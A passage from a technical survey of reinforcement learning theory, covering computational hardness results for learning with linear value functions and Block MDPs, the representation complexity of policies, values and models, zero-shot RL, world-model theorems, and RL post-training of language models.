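Kane, Liu and colleagues showed that learning in a single MDP can be hard in the same way, even when transitions are deterministic, there are only two or three actions, and Q★ and V★ are both exactly linear in *d* known features. Polynomially many samples are enough for such tasks, but unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm that runs in time polynomial in *d* can reliably find a policy whose value is within ¼ of the best.

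The proof starts from a 3-SAT formula that has at most one solution. Valiant and Vazirani proved that a fast randomised algorithm for such formulas would imply NP = RP, so this restriction doesn't make the problem easy.

For example, take three variables and a formula whose only solution is *x*₁ true, *x*₂ true and *x*₃ false. A clause that contains all three variables rules out one of the eight assignments, so the formula has seven clauses. Each state of the MDP consists of an assignment and the number of steps taken so far. The agent starts with every variable false. Each of its three actions flips one variable in the first clause that the current assignment violates.

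At the start, the violated clause is "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃". Flipping *x*₁ or *x*₂ brings the agent closer to the solution, and flipping *x*₃ takes it further away. If it flips *x*₁, the assignment then violates "not *x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃", and flipping *x*₂ completes the solution. With a hundred variables, the agent still has only three actions in each state. At least one of them brings it closer to the solution, because the solution satisfies the violated clause and so must differ from the current assignment in at least one of that clause's variables.

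The episode ends at the solution or after H steps. The agent then receives a reward of 1 with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{\ell+k}{H+v}\right)^{r},$$

where ℓ is the number of steps taken, *k* the number of variables that are still wrong and *v* the number of variables. The number *r* is a parameter of the construction, and H is *v*^*r*. With three variables and *r* = 2, an episode lasts up to nine steps. An agent that goes straight to the solution arrives after two steps and is rewarded with probability (10/12)², or 0.69. An agent that never finds the solution has a chance of at most (2/12)², or 0.03.

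The same expression gives V★ in every state. A correct flip adds one step and removes one wrong variable, so ℓ + *k* stays the same, while a wrong flip increases it by two. The start has value 0.69, and the state after a wrong first flip has value (8/12)², or 0.44.

To see that V★ is linear, write true as +1 and false as −1, and let *w* be the current assignment and *w*★ the solution. The number of wrong variables is then (3 − *w*·*w*★)/2, so

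$$V^{\star}=\left(\frac{7}{8}-\frac{\ell}{12}+\frac{w\cdot w^{\star}}{24}\right)^{2}.$$

Expanding the square gives seven terms. Each is a number the agent can compute from the state, multiplied by a weight that is the same in all states. The weights are 1, the three entries of *w*★ and the three products of two different entries. V★ is therefore exactly linear in seven features. In general, 2*v*^*r* features are enough, and the features of the next state work for Q★.

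### Why a fast learner would solve the formula

We could solve a formula by building this MDP and running a fast learning algorithm on it. The formula determines the transitions, the features and the reward at the solution, but the rewards after H steps depend on the distance to the unknown solution, so Kane, Liu and colleagues replace them with zeros. With 100 variables and *r* = 4, the true rewards would be nonzero less than once in 10²⁴ episodes, so a fast algorithm would almost certainly have seen only zeros anyway. If the algorithm finds a good policy, that policy must lead to the solution, because no other policy gets enough reward.

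The obstacle is therefore the search for the solution. An agent given the formula would need no samples, only enough time to search the 2^*v* assignments.

The problem is hard only because the rewards are random. If the agent received the probability itself as its reward, it could work out from a single episode how many variables were still wrong. Kane, Lovett and colleagues point out that when both transitions and rewards are deterministic, Wen and Van Roy's method runs in time proportional to *d*H.

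The theorem describes how running time grows, and it applies only to very large tasks. If a learner's running time were proportional to *d*, the reduction would use *r* = 8 and solve formulas in about *v*²⁴ steps. Ignoring constants, this is faster than trying all 2^*v* assignments only when there are more than about 180 variables, and at that size the construction has about 2 × 10¹⁸ features.

### From polynomial to exponential

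The proof does not rule out algorithms that are slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential, since an agent that plays enough episodes eventually collects informative rewards at the last step. In 2023, Kane, Lovett and colleagues closed most of this gap. They assume the randomised exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that every randomised algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. They show that learning with linear Q★ and V★ then takes time exponential in about min{*d*^(1/4), *H*^(1/4)}, up to logarithmic factors. Known algorithms take time exponential in about min{*d*, √*H*}, so the problem is feasible if either the number of features or the horizon is small.

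Hiding the solution for longer requires rewards that shrink exponentially with the number of flips. But an exponential function is not a low-degree polynomial, so a small set of features could no longer represent the values. Kane, Lovett and colleagues solve this by dividing the episode into rounds. The reward contains one factor for each round, a low-degree polynomial that decreases with the number of flips in that round. The penalty per flip is larger in later rounds, so the best plan is to correct every wrong variable in the current round.

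An agent could otherwise keep its reward high by flipping nothing, so the environment forces it to flip variables in violated clauses first. The proof also uses formulas that either have a solution or have at least a fixed share of their clauses violated under every assignment. An assignment that violates fewer clauses therefore shows that a solution exists. Until the agent finds such an assignment, it must make many flips in every round, and the reward becomes exponentially small.

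Features that are exact for more policies may not make the computation feasible. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, assume that the features are exact for the value function of every policy in a given set, and ask for a policy nearly as good as the best in that set. They study two sets of policies, both of which score each action by a weighted sum of a second group of features:

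- **Greedy policies** take the action with the highest score. Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard.
- **Softmax policies** choose at random and favour actions with higher scores. Under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, the time needed is exponential in about *d*^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, if the permitted loss is small enough.

Both results hold even when the agent has a generative model. Efficient algorithms do exist in that setting if the features are exact for every possible policy. The set of policies for which the features are exact therefore has to be rich enough, and including the optimal policy and infinitely many others does not guarantee this.

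### Is prediction to blame?

A task might be infeasible only because the agent has to solve a hard prediction problem. A proof of that kind of hardness would be a poor guide to practice, since engineers routinely train neural networks to make predictions, including in cases that are intractable in theory. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore asked in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* whether reinforcement learning would still be hard if prediction were easy.

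One example of a Block MDP is a building where each camera image comes from one of a few rooms, and a robot could work out the room from the image if it had the right decoding function. The number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of rooms, actions and steps, and in the logarithm of the number of candidate decoding functions. But known general methods take time polynomial in the number of candidates, which is on the order of exp(*n*) when the candidates are networks with *n* neurons.

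The matching prediction problem is regression. The learner receives images labelled 0 or 1, where the probability of a 1 depends only on the room, and has to estimate that probability for new images. Reinforcement learning in Block MDPs is at least as hard, because regression is the special case where an episode has one step.

Theorists often treat prediction as solved by giving the algorithm an oracle, a subroutine that solves a certain kind of prediction problem. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time, not counting the oracle's own work. In practice, a trained neural network takes the oracle's place. Not every sample-efficient algorithm can benefit from an oracle. Jiang and colleagues' method for problems with low Bellman rank covers Block MDPs, but Golowich and colleagues point out that its steps are intractable even in MDPs with a small table of states.

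### Parities with noise

Golowich and colleagues' proof relies on a problem from cryptography called learning parities with noise. Someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of *n* bits. The learner sees random strings, each with a label that is 1 if the secret positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, if the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the string 1101 has ones in two of them, so its label is 0. Each label is then flipped with probability ½ − δ. The learner has to find the secret positions.

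Without noise, this is a system of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. The usual method adds equations together, but adding two noisy examples gives a noisier one. If δ = 0.1, each label is right 60% of the time. The sum of two labels is right when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In general, adding two examples shrinks an advantage of δ over a coin toss to 2δ².

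Parity learning itself needs few samples but a lot of computation. On the order of *n*/δ² examples are enough to identify the secret, or roughly 10,000 when *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1. But a learner that tests every possible secret must check 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Faster methods are known, but none runs in polynomial time at a fixed noise level.

Golowich and colleagues assume that no algorithm can learn parities in time polynomial in 1/δ at noise levels where δ is extremely small, of order 2^(−*n*/log log *n*). The number of examples needed is polynomial in 1/δ, so the assumption concerns computation alone.

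### Exploring without labels

The simplest version of their argument uses a Block MDP with two steps. The hidden state starts as a bit *b*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Action 0 keeps the bit and action 1 flips it. The agent aims to reach state 0 at the second step every time, so it has to choose the action equal to *b*. Each observation contains a random string and a noisy parity of the string's bits at certain secret positions, which is flipped if the hidden bit is 1. It also contains an encrypted copy of the hidden bit, so that anyone who knows the secret positions can read the state.

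In the regression problem, the learner also gets a label for each observation. Suppose the label matches the hidden bit 75% of the time. Adding the label to the noisy parity usually cancels the bit and leaves an ordinary parity example. If the parity noise has δ = 0.01, this example has an advantage of 2 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.005.

An exploring agent has no labels, only the two observations from each episode, whose hidden bits differ by an action it knows. Adding the observations cancels the bits but combines their parity noise, which leaves an advantage of 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002. The number of examples needed grows as one over the square of the advantage, so it rises from about 40,000 for regression to 25 million for exploration, before other factors. Under the assumption about small δ, the agent's computing time rises much more steeply at some noise levels.

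This version only shows that it's hard to reach a state every time, because an agent that picks actions at random already reaches each state half the time. Golowich and colleagues therefore extend the construction to longer episodes, in which random actions rarely reach some of the states. The agent must then find a set of policies that together reach every hidden state as often as possible, up to a polynomial factor. They prove that for any constant *C*, there are Block MDPs in which this exploration takes longer than regression by a factor of at least (HSA log|Φ|)^*C*, where S is the number of hidden states and Φ is the set of decoding functions. Regression in these tasks is feasible only on the kinds of data that the MDPs can produce, which are also the kinds an exploring agent would be likely to use.

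They prove a stronger result for agents that pursue a reward and have a regression oracle. The result assumes that some pseudorandom permutations, which are ways of scrambling data that look random to any fast algorithm, take nearly exponential time to tell from truly random ones. Under this assumption, an agent in some Block MDPs needs either exponential time or an oracle with exponentially small error.

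The oracle doesn't help because the agent has no informative question to ask it. In the two-step example, the second hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either action, so if the agent tries to predict from the second observation which action it took, the best prediction is always ½. The hard tasks extend this property to many steps. Any two fixed sequences of actions lead to each hidden state with the same probabilities, so the observation that follows doesn't help the agent predict which sequence it took.

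Regression is enough in several easier settings, according to Golowich and colleagues:

- The agent already has a dataset that covers everything any policy might reach.
- The episode has one step, so random actions explore it fully.
- The hidden transitions are deterministic, so the agent can reach every state with a fixed sequence of actions.
- Q★ has a gap between the best action and the others.

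### Which prediction problems are enough?

The two-step example suggests that the agent would do better to show the oracle two observations and ask whether one followed the other. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, call this two-context regression. The learner receives labelled pairs of observations, and the probability of a label may depend on the hidden states behind both observations.

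Their algorithm builds on an earlier one, HOMER, and explores one step at a time. For each action, it collects real pairs, in which the second observation followed the first, and fake pairs, which combine observations from different episodes. The oracle learns to estimate the probability that a pair is real. In the two-step example with equal numbers of real and fake pairs, this probability is 2/3 when the two hidden bits fit the action and 0 when they don't. Observations from the same hidden state always get the same estimates, so the algorithm can group observations by their estimates and train a policy to reach each group before moving to the next step.

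With a two-context oracle, this exploration takes polynomial time and polynomially many episodes in any Block MDP. It also achieves the stricter goal of reaching each hidden state almost as often as the policy that reaches that state most often.

Rohatgi and Foster also prove the converse, provided that two of the hidden states are always directly visible. A fast exploration algorithm can then solve two-context regression if the data is turned into a two-step game. The agent sees the first observation of a pair and guesses the label *y* with a number *a* between 0 and 1. The game then shows the second observation with probability 1 − (*a* − *y*)², and a blank screen otherwise. If the label is 1 in 70% of cases, the best guess is 0.7, which reveals the second observation 79% of the time. A policy that reaches a certain hidden state as often as possible must therefore predict the labels well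 for pairs that end in that state. A further regression on the second observation determines which policy's prediction to use for a new pair.

Ordinary regression is enough if the agent has a local simulator. In the two-step example, the agent can return to one starting observation many times. From there, action 0 always leads to the same hidden bit and action 1 to the other, so the agent's actions are perfect labels for the second observation, and the advantage is δ instead of 2δ². Earlier results showed that a local simulator can reduce the number of samples needed, and this one shows that it can also reduce computation.

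The same approach fails in low-rank MDPs. Like linear MDPs, these have linear transition probabilities, but the agent has to find the right features among a set of candidates. Rohatgi and Foster construct examples in which each observation is a point in space and the hidden state depends on which side of a plane the point lies. Regression is feasible in these tasks but, under an assumption called continuous learning with errors, exploration is not, even with a local simulator. In a Block MDP, the hidden state alone determines how likely an observation is to follow one action rather than another, so a regression oracle can learn to predict that likelihood. In the low-rank examples, the likelihood can depend on every detail of the observation. Rohatgi and Foster leave open which kind of prediction would be enough in low-rank MDPs.

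### What the results assume

Every negative result about computing time here depends on a conjecture.

| Result | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| No fast method for the best single policy for several known MDPs | P ≠ NP |
| No fast method for POMDPs | P ≠ PSPACE |
| No polynomial-time learning with linear Q★ and V★ | NP ≠ RP |
| Exponential time with linear Q★ and V★ | Randomised exponential time hypothesis |
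| No polynomial-time learning with linear values for greedy policies | P ≠ NP |
| Exponential time with linear values for softmax policies | Randomised exponential time hypothesis |
| Exploring Block MDPs is harder than regression | Parities with extreme noise are hard to learn |
| A regression oracle is not enough to find a good policy in Block MDPs | Pseudorandom permutations with nearly exponential security |
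| Regression is not enough to explore low-rank MDPs | Continuous learning with errors is hard |
| Two-context regression is enough to explore Block MDPs, and exploration is at least as hard | None, though the second half needs two visible states |

If P equals NP, all the other assumptions fail too, except possibly P ≠ PSPACE. P ≠ NP and the exponential time hypothesis are about the hardest formulas, so the tasks built from those formulas may be rare and contrived. The parity assumption is about randomly chosen secrets and strings, so it implies that typical members of a family of tasks are hard, but it is a stronger assumption. When Golowich and colleagues published their work in 2024, nobody had used a worst-case conjecture such as P ≠ NP to prove that Block MDPs are hard.

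## How complex must a generalising agent's policy, values or model be?

An agent that has found a good policy still has to store it, and a neural network with a fixed number of layers can compute only some functions. For the same task, the policy, the value function and the model of the environment can differ greatly in complexity.

### Depth and size

Theorists often measure a function's complexity by the circuits that compute it. A Boolean circuit passes bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

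A shallow circuit may need far more gates than a deeper one that computes the same function. Suppose a circuit must compute parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, for strings of 40 bits. If it has one layer of AND gates that feed a single OR gate, each AND gate has to check all 40 bits, because flipping an unchecked bit would change the parity but not the gate's output. Each AND gate therefore recognises only one string, so the circuit needs one for every string with an odd number of ones, or about 550 billion. A deeper circuit can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, using only 39 small sub-circuits arranged in six levels.

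The class AC⁰ contains the functions computable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can take any number of inputs. Adding two numbers is in AC⁰, but parity and majority (whether more than half of the bits are ones) are not. The class TC⁰ also allows gates that compute majority, and it contains parity. TC⁰ lies inside P, but nobody has proved that P is larger.

### A simple environment with complex values

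Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a task's transitions and rewards can be in AC⁰ when its optimal value function, V★, is not. In their simplest example, the state is a string of bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all the bits are zero. Flipping two bits never changes the parity, so V★ is positive exactly when the number of ones is even. A circuit for V★ would therefore compute parity, which AC⁰ circuits cannot do.

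Their main family of tasks uses majority. Picture a row of seven switches and a pointer. At each step, the agent either flips the switch at the pointer or moves the pointer on. It earns 1 per step once the pointer has reached its final position and the switches match a target pattern. The pointer needs seven moves, and the episode lasts 15 steps. If *k* switches are wrong at the start, the agent spends 7 + *k* steps getting ready, so

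$$V^{\star} = 15-(7+k) = 8-k.$$

The first of *k*'s three binary digits is 1 exactly when *k* is at least 4, that is, when more than half of the switches are wrong. Anyone with a circuit for V★ could therefore compute majority by subtracting the circuit's output from 8 and reading the first digit. Subtraction is in AC⁰ but majority is not, so V★ can't be in AC⁰. The best policy, by contrast, is very simple, since the agent just flips the switch at the pointer if it is wrong and otherwise moves on.

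This gap may not matter much for neural networks. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) notes that V★ is in TC⁰ here, and that a network with a constant number of layers can compute majority.

### Is the model always the simplest?

Feng and Zhong therefore constructed tasks with larger gaps. In the first, the state contains a 3-SAT formula. The agent can give up at once for a reward of 0.5, or it can set the variables one by one and earn 1 if they satisfy the formula. Checking an assignment is easy, so the model is in AC⁰. But the agent should start setting variables if and only if the formula has a solution, so choosing even the first action optimally is NP-complete.

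The difficulty comes from generalising, because the policy has to handle every formula of a given length. For any single formula, a policy could store the solution.

In the second task, the state contains a circuit and the values of the gates that the agent has evaluated so far. Each action evaluates one gate, and the agent earns a reward if the circuit's final output is 1. The best policy is to evaluate the gates in order, which takes no foresight. V★ at the start depends on the final output, so computing it means evaluating the whole circuit. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in P to speed up with parallel computation. Feng and Zhong extend both constructions to any NP-complete or P-complete problem.

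| Tasks | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches and pointer | AC⁰ | AC⁰ | TC⁰ but not AC⁰ |
| 3-SAT, or any NP-complete problem | AC⁰ | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Circuit evaluation, or any P-complete problem | AC⁰ | AC⁰ | P-complete |

A standard feedforward network or transformer with a constant number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC⁰. Such networks can represent the model in both the circuit tasks and the 3-SAT tasks, but they cannot represent the optimal values in the circuit tasks unless TC⁰ equals P, or the optimal policy in the 3-SAT tasks unless TC⁰ equals NP.

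If there are not too many actions, a policy is never much more complex than Q★, because the agent can compare the actions' values and pick the highest. The model, however, can be the most complex of the three, although Feng and Zhong suggest that it is generally the simplest, followed by the policy and then the values. They mention tasks with complicated transitions and no rewards as exceptions, but consider them untypical. The corridor where every cell is slippery to a different degree is a fairly ordinary counterexample, because its best policy is "go right" while its model needs a separate number for each cell.

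An agent with a simple model still has to plan. If it stores only the model of a 3-SAT task, it has to solve the formula whenever it acts.

Both groups tested the ranking on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Zhu and colleagues fitted small networks to the transitions, rewards and Q★ of five robots and found by far the largest errors for Q★. Feng and Zhong used four robots and also fitted the policy. In every setting, the values had the largest error, followed by the policy, then the model.

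I would not rely heavily on these experiments. They used trained agents in place of optimal ones, so the policy the networks had to fit was itself the output of a network. Also, a robot's position changes little in one step, so a network can predict much of the next state by copying the current one.

### Paying for the hardest state

A policy can overcome the limit on depth by computing for longer, but it may not need to compute for equally long in every state. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) construct one-step tasks in which a policy with a fixed running time must take more than *n*² computing steps in every state to always choose the right action. A policy that adapts its running time to the state can also always choose correctly, but takes at most about *cn* steps on average, for some constant *c*.

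Each state is a string of *n* + 1 bits. If the first bit is 0, the state is easy and the right action is always 0. If the first bit is 1, the remaining bits may contain a computer program. If that program finishes within *n*² steps when given this state as input, the right action is the opposite of its output.

Any policy that always finishes within *n*² steps chooses the wrong action in at least one hard state. That state contains the policy's own program, and the right action there is by definition the one the policy doesn't choose. A policy that is always right must therefore take more than *n*² steps in the hard state that contains its own program. If its running time is fixed, it takes that long in the easy states too. The adaptive policy stops early in easy states, and hard states are so rare that they add at most one step to its average.

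Adapting lowers only the average number of computation steps. The adaptive policy still needs more than *n*² of them in its hardest state, so it would not help a robot that has to meet a deadline at every time step. The proof also requires states long enough to hold the policy's program and a marker of the same length. For a network with half a million 32-bit parameters, each state would have to be more than 32 million bits long. The theorem is a reason to try adaptive policies, but it gives no bound for networks of realistic size.

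Looped Actor applies one transformer block repeatedly, up to 16 times, until its choice of action stops changing much. In experiments on Boxoban, a set of box-pushing puzzles, it solved about twice as many puzzles as a transformer with 16 separate blocks and 16 times as many parameters. On 20 robotic manipulation tasks, the two were about equal, with average success rates of 69.7% and 68.5%. With a single pass through the block, the average was 33%.

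In the puzzles it solved, Looped Actor used about six loops when one push remained and more than ten when 19 remained, but the number of loops had no clear relation to difficulty in the puzzles it failed. A version fixed at 16 loops did equally well, but the adaptive version was over 60% faster. Versions fixed at four or eight loops did substantially worse.

### Every reward function in *d* numbers

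An agent with many tasks may have to store much more than an agent with one. Suppose the environment stays the same but the reward changes, and the agent must act well without practice or planning. It cannot store a separate policy for every possible reward function, because there are infinitely many.

An agent can reuse knowledge by storing where a policy leads. Suppose a robot with reliable wheels starts in cell 3 of the corridor, always goes right and stays in cell 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted visits are 1 to cell 3, 0.9 to cell 4 and 8.1 to cell 5. For any rewards on the cells, the policy's value is the sum of each cell's visits times its reward. If the reward is 2 in cell 4, −1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, the value is 1.8 − 8.1 = −6.3, which the robot can work out without new experience.

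With 10,000 states, a full table of visits has 100 million entries for each policy, so the agent has to compress it. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, compare the main methods:

- Successor features assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features, *r* = φ·*w*. The agent stores ψ, the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy, and computes Q = ψ·*w* for a new reward.
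- Forward-backward representations approximate the table itself by inner products, *F*(*s*,*a*,*z*)·*B*(*s′*), where *s′* is a future state. The agent turns a new reward into a code *z* of *d* numbers by averaging *r*(*s*)*B*(*s*) over its data. It then picks the action with the highest *F*(*s*,*a*,*z*)·*z*.

An agent with successor features for several policies can take, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. If policy *i* is optimal for weights *w*ᵢ, and *w*ᵣ are the weights that the agent fits to the new reward, its loss is at most

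$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|\phi\|\min_i\|w_r-w_i\| + \|r-\phi\cdot w_r\|\Big) + C\,\max_i\|\psi_i-\tilde\psi_i\|,$$

where ψ̃ᵢ are the learned features and *C* depends on the reward. The first term is large if no stored policy was trained for a similar reward. The second is large if *d* features cannot express the reward, and the third if the agent has learned ψ badly. With γ = 0.95, the factor in front is 40, so a misfit of 0.01 in the reward can cost 0.4, when the most an agent could earn at 1 per step is 20.

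Forward-backward representations need no assumption about the reward, so they avoid the second term, but they have another error if *d* numbers are too few to reproduce the table of visits. Di Ventura and colleagues calculated all the errors exactly in a grid of four rooms with 104 states. As *d* grew, the reward error of successor features vanished, and so did part of the error from compressing the table. But methods that use one function for all tasks became harder to fit, and the methods' total errors stayed comparable.

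When *d* is too small, the agent's code loses information about the reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) proved that the best policy for a code is the optimal policy for the average of all the rewards that share it. If the two corridors with the dock at opposite ends get the same code, the agent always goes to the likelier end, even though it has been told where the dock is. Its policy is therefore optimal only in expectation.

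*SUAF*, by Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), gives an exact formula for a related loss. It concerns the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the average choice of a fixed policy. An action's effects on the future split into independent patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. If the agent keeps the *k* strongest patterns, the worst error in the delayed part of the advantage, over all rewards of size at most 1, is

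$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\sigma_{k+1},$$

and no other choice of *k* features does better. With γ = 0.95, the error is 0.95 if the next pattern has strength 0.05, and 0.095 if it has strength 0.005. How many features an agent needs therefore depends on how quickly the strengths fall, which is a property of the environment and the policy.

The immediate reward can't be compressed this way, because it can differ arbitrarily between actions in every state. Tang and colleagues show that if the agent compresses it along with the delayed part, the worst-case error stays above a fixed floor until *k* reaches S(A − 1), which is 312 for 104 states and four actions. Computing the immediate reward separately avoids this problem. Their formula covers only one round of improvement on a fixed policy, so it doesn't give the number of features an optimal policy needs for every reward.

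### Must a general agent contain a model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this can't be right for agents that are competent at enough goals, in the sense that their behaviour determines the environment's transition probabilities. The theorem has these premises:

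- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random.
- Its goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, such as "reach cell 5, then be in cell 4 at the next step", and either-or combinations of such sequences.
- For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

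Anyone who can ask the agent what it would do can then estimate every transition probability *P* to within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses bets that the agent must choose between. For example, the robot whose wheels slip one time in ten is in a corridor where it can leave its dock. It must make 100 attempts to move right from cell 3, and its first action is a bet on how many will succeed. "Left" bets on at most *k* successes, and "right" bets on more than *k*. The better bet is "right" for *k* = 89, with a 58% chance of winning, and "left" for *k* = 90, with a 55% chance. A perfect robot therefore switches from "right" to "left" between these two values, which reveals that its wheels grip about 90% of the time.

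An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late. This goal has 201 subgoals, two per attempt and one for the first action. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.03. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound is 0.003, so the agent may not know whether such a rare event can happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because it has to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work.

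In the slippery corridor, a robot can reach the dock without knowing how slippery the floor is, but it must know this to decide whether to bet on 90 successes.

One reason to be careful with the result is the word "contain". The theorem shows that an outsider can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the agent stores them in a usable form or plans with them. A giant table of goals and actions would satisfy the theorem too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for everything from learned simulators to video generators, so readers can easily take the theorem to prove more than it does.

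The goals are also strange. The bet on 100 attempts, written out in full, combines 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of successes and failures. An agent could be very good at everything its users want and still be bad at such bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) weakens this premise by showing that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

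Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and agents that act at random. For random choices in a fully observed environment, δ must be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite bets wins half the time. That is always at least half the best possible chance, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed error for the slipping robot rises from 0.03 to about 0.05.

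The assumption that the agent can always get from any state to any other seems harder to defend in practice. A robot that falls down the stairs can't go back and repeat the attempt 99 times. The theorem also covers only new goals in one fixed environment, so a robot could satisfy its conditions in one corridor without having any information about how slippery the next one is.

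## Do the lower bounds apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the state. Each response is a path down a tree. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, the task resembles the tree with one rewarded leaf. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens and responses of 128 tokens, this tree has about 5 × 10¹⁹² leaves, and real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens.

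Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a base model that has already learned to predict the next token from a large body of text. An agent that picked tokens at random would almost never find the answer, but a base model that picks a suitable token 99% of the time gets through a 100-token solution in more than a third of its attempts. At 90% it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and at 50% about once in 10³⁰. Whether the exponential bound matters in practice therefore depends on how good the base model already is.

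### How pre-training changes the odds

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) uses the parity of *d* bits as an example. Most of the training texts give only the bits and the answer, but a share *p* also show the working, which is the running parity after each bit. Predicting the answer in one step probably takes exponentially many examples, but each line of the working is easy to predict because it depends only on the previous line and one new bit.

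After pre-training, the model shows its working with probability *p*, and its answer is then correct. Otherwise it guesses and is correct half the time. If *p* is 0.25, then 62.5% of its responses are correct, and 40% of those correct responses show the working. If the model trains only on its correct responses, the share with working rises from 25% to 40%. Each round doubles the odds of showing the working, so a model that starts at one in a million reaches one in two after about 20 rounds. The early rounds must be large enough to include some responses with working, which is why the theorem of Tsilivis and colleagues requires that *p* not be exponentially small in *d*.

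In the experiments with 50 bits and *p* = 0.25, a model that always chose its most likely next token was still no more accurate than chance after about ten million training texts. Reinforcement learning then brought it to full accuracy with a tiny fraction as many samples, if pre-training had been long enough.

### Coverage by the base model

Coverage is how much probability the base model gives to near-optimal responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the coefficient

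$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)},$$

where *x* is a prompt and *y* a response. The policy π★ maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β is the weight of that penalty. If the base model gives the only good response once in a million attempts, and π★ gives it almost every time, then C is about a million.

Foster and colleagues count the responses that the learner samples from the model separately from the responses whose reward it checks. They study policies that multiply the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on a weighted sum of *d* features. The number of checks can then be polynomial in *d* no matter how poor the coverage is, because every check helps to estimate the same *d* weights.

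Good coverage is still necessary for a short running time. Even a learner that has good estimates of the weights has to find a response with a high predicted reward, and it can get responses only by sampling. If rewards differ by at most 1, any algorithm must either check at least an eighth of all possible responses or, in the worst case, draw a number of samples of order

$$\min\left\{C,\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ e^{\beta^2 d/2}\right\}.$$

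With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, this can be as large as 7 × 10¹⁰, ignoring constants. The proof uses a single prompt with one good response, which the learner must find. The learner can sample the base model until that response appears, which takes about C samples, or it can search for weights that make the response likely. The weight search is exponential in *d*, for much the same reason that exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors fit in *d* dimensions.

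The SpannerSampling algorithm needs few checks and a number of samples polynomial in C. It draws many responses from the base model and checks only those whose features differ enough from those already checked. This makes sense when checking a response takes much longer than generating one, for example because an expert has to read each proof.

### Rewarding the answer or each step

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse a simple version of the policy gradient methods that engineers use. The method samples a response and, if it earns a reward, adjusts the model to make that response more likely. They train only the last layer. The rest of the network provides a fixed feature vector φ, of length at most 1, for each possible next token. The last layer computes a weighted sum of these features, and a higher sum makes that token more likely.

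They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, y★, which consists of N tokens from a vocabulary of *k*. They also assume a margin γ. At every position, some weight vector *w*★ of length 1 must score the correct next token at least γ higher than any other token *y*, provided that the response so far is correct:

$$w^{\star}\cdot\phi(x,y^{\star}_{1:i})\ \ge\ w^{\star}\cdot\phi(x,y^{\star}_{1:i-1},y)+\gamma.$$

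A learner that sees the correct responses then needs only about 1/(γ²ε) of them to reach an error of ε, however long they are.

With an outcome reward, the learner finds out only whether the finished response is correct. Let α be the likelihood, which is the base model's probability of writing the correct response. On prompts where the likelihood is at least α, a variant of policy gradient reaches an error of ε with a number of reward queries of order

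$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

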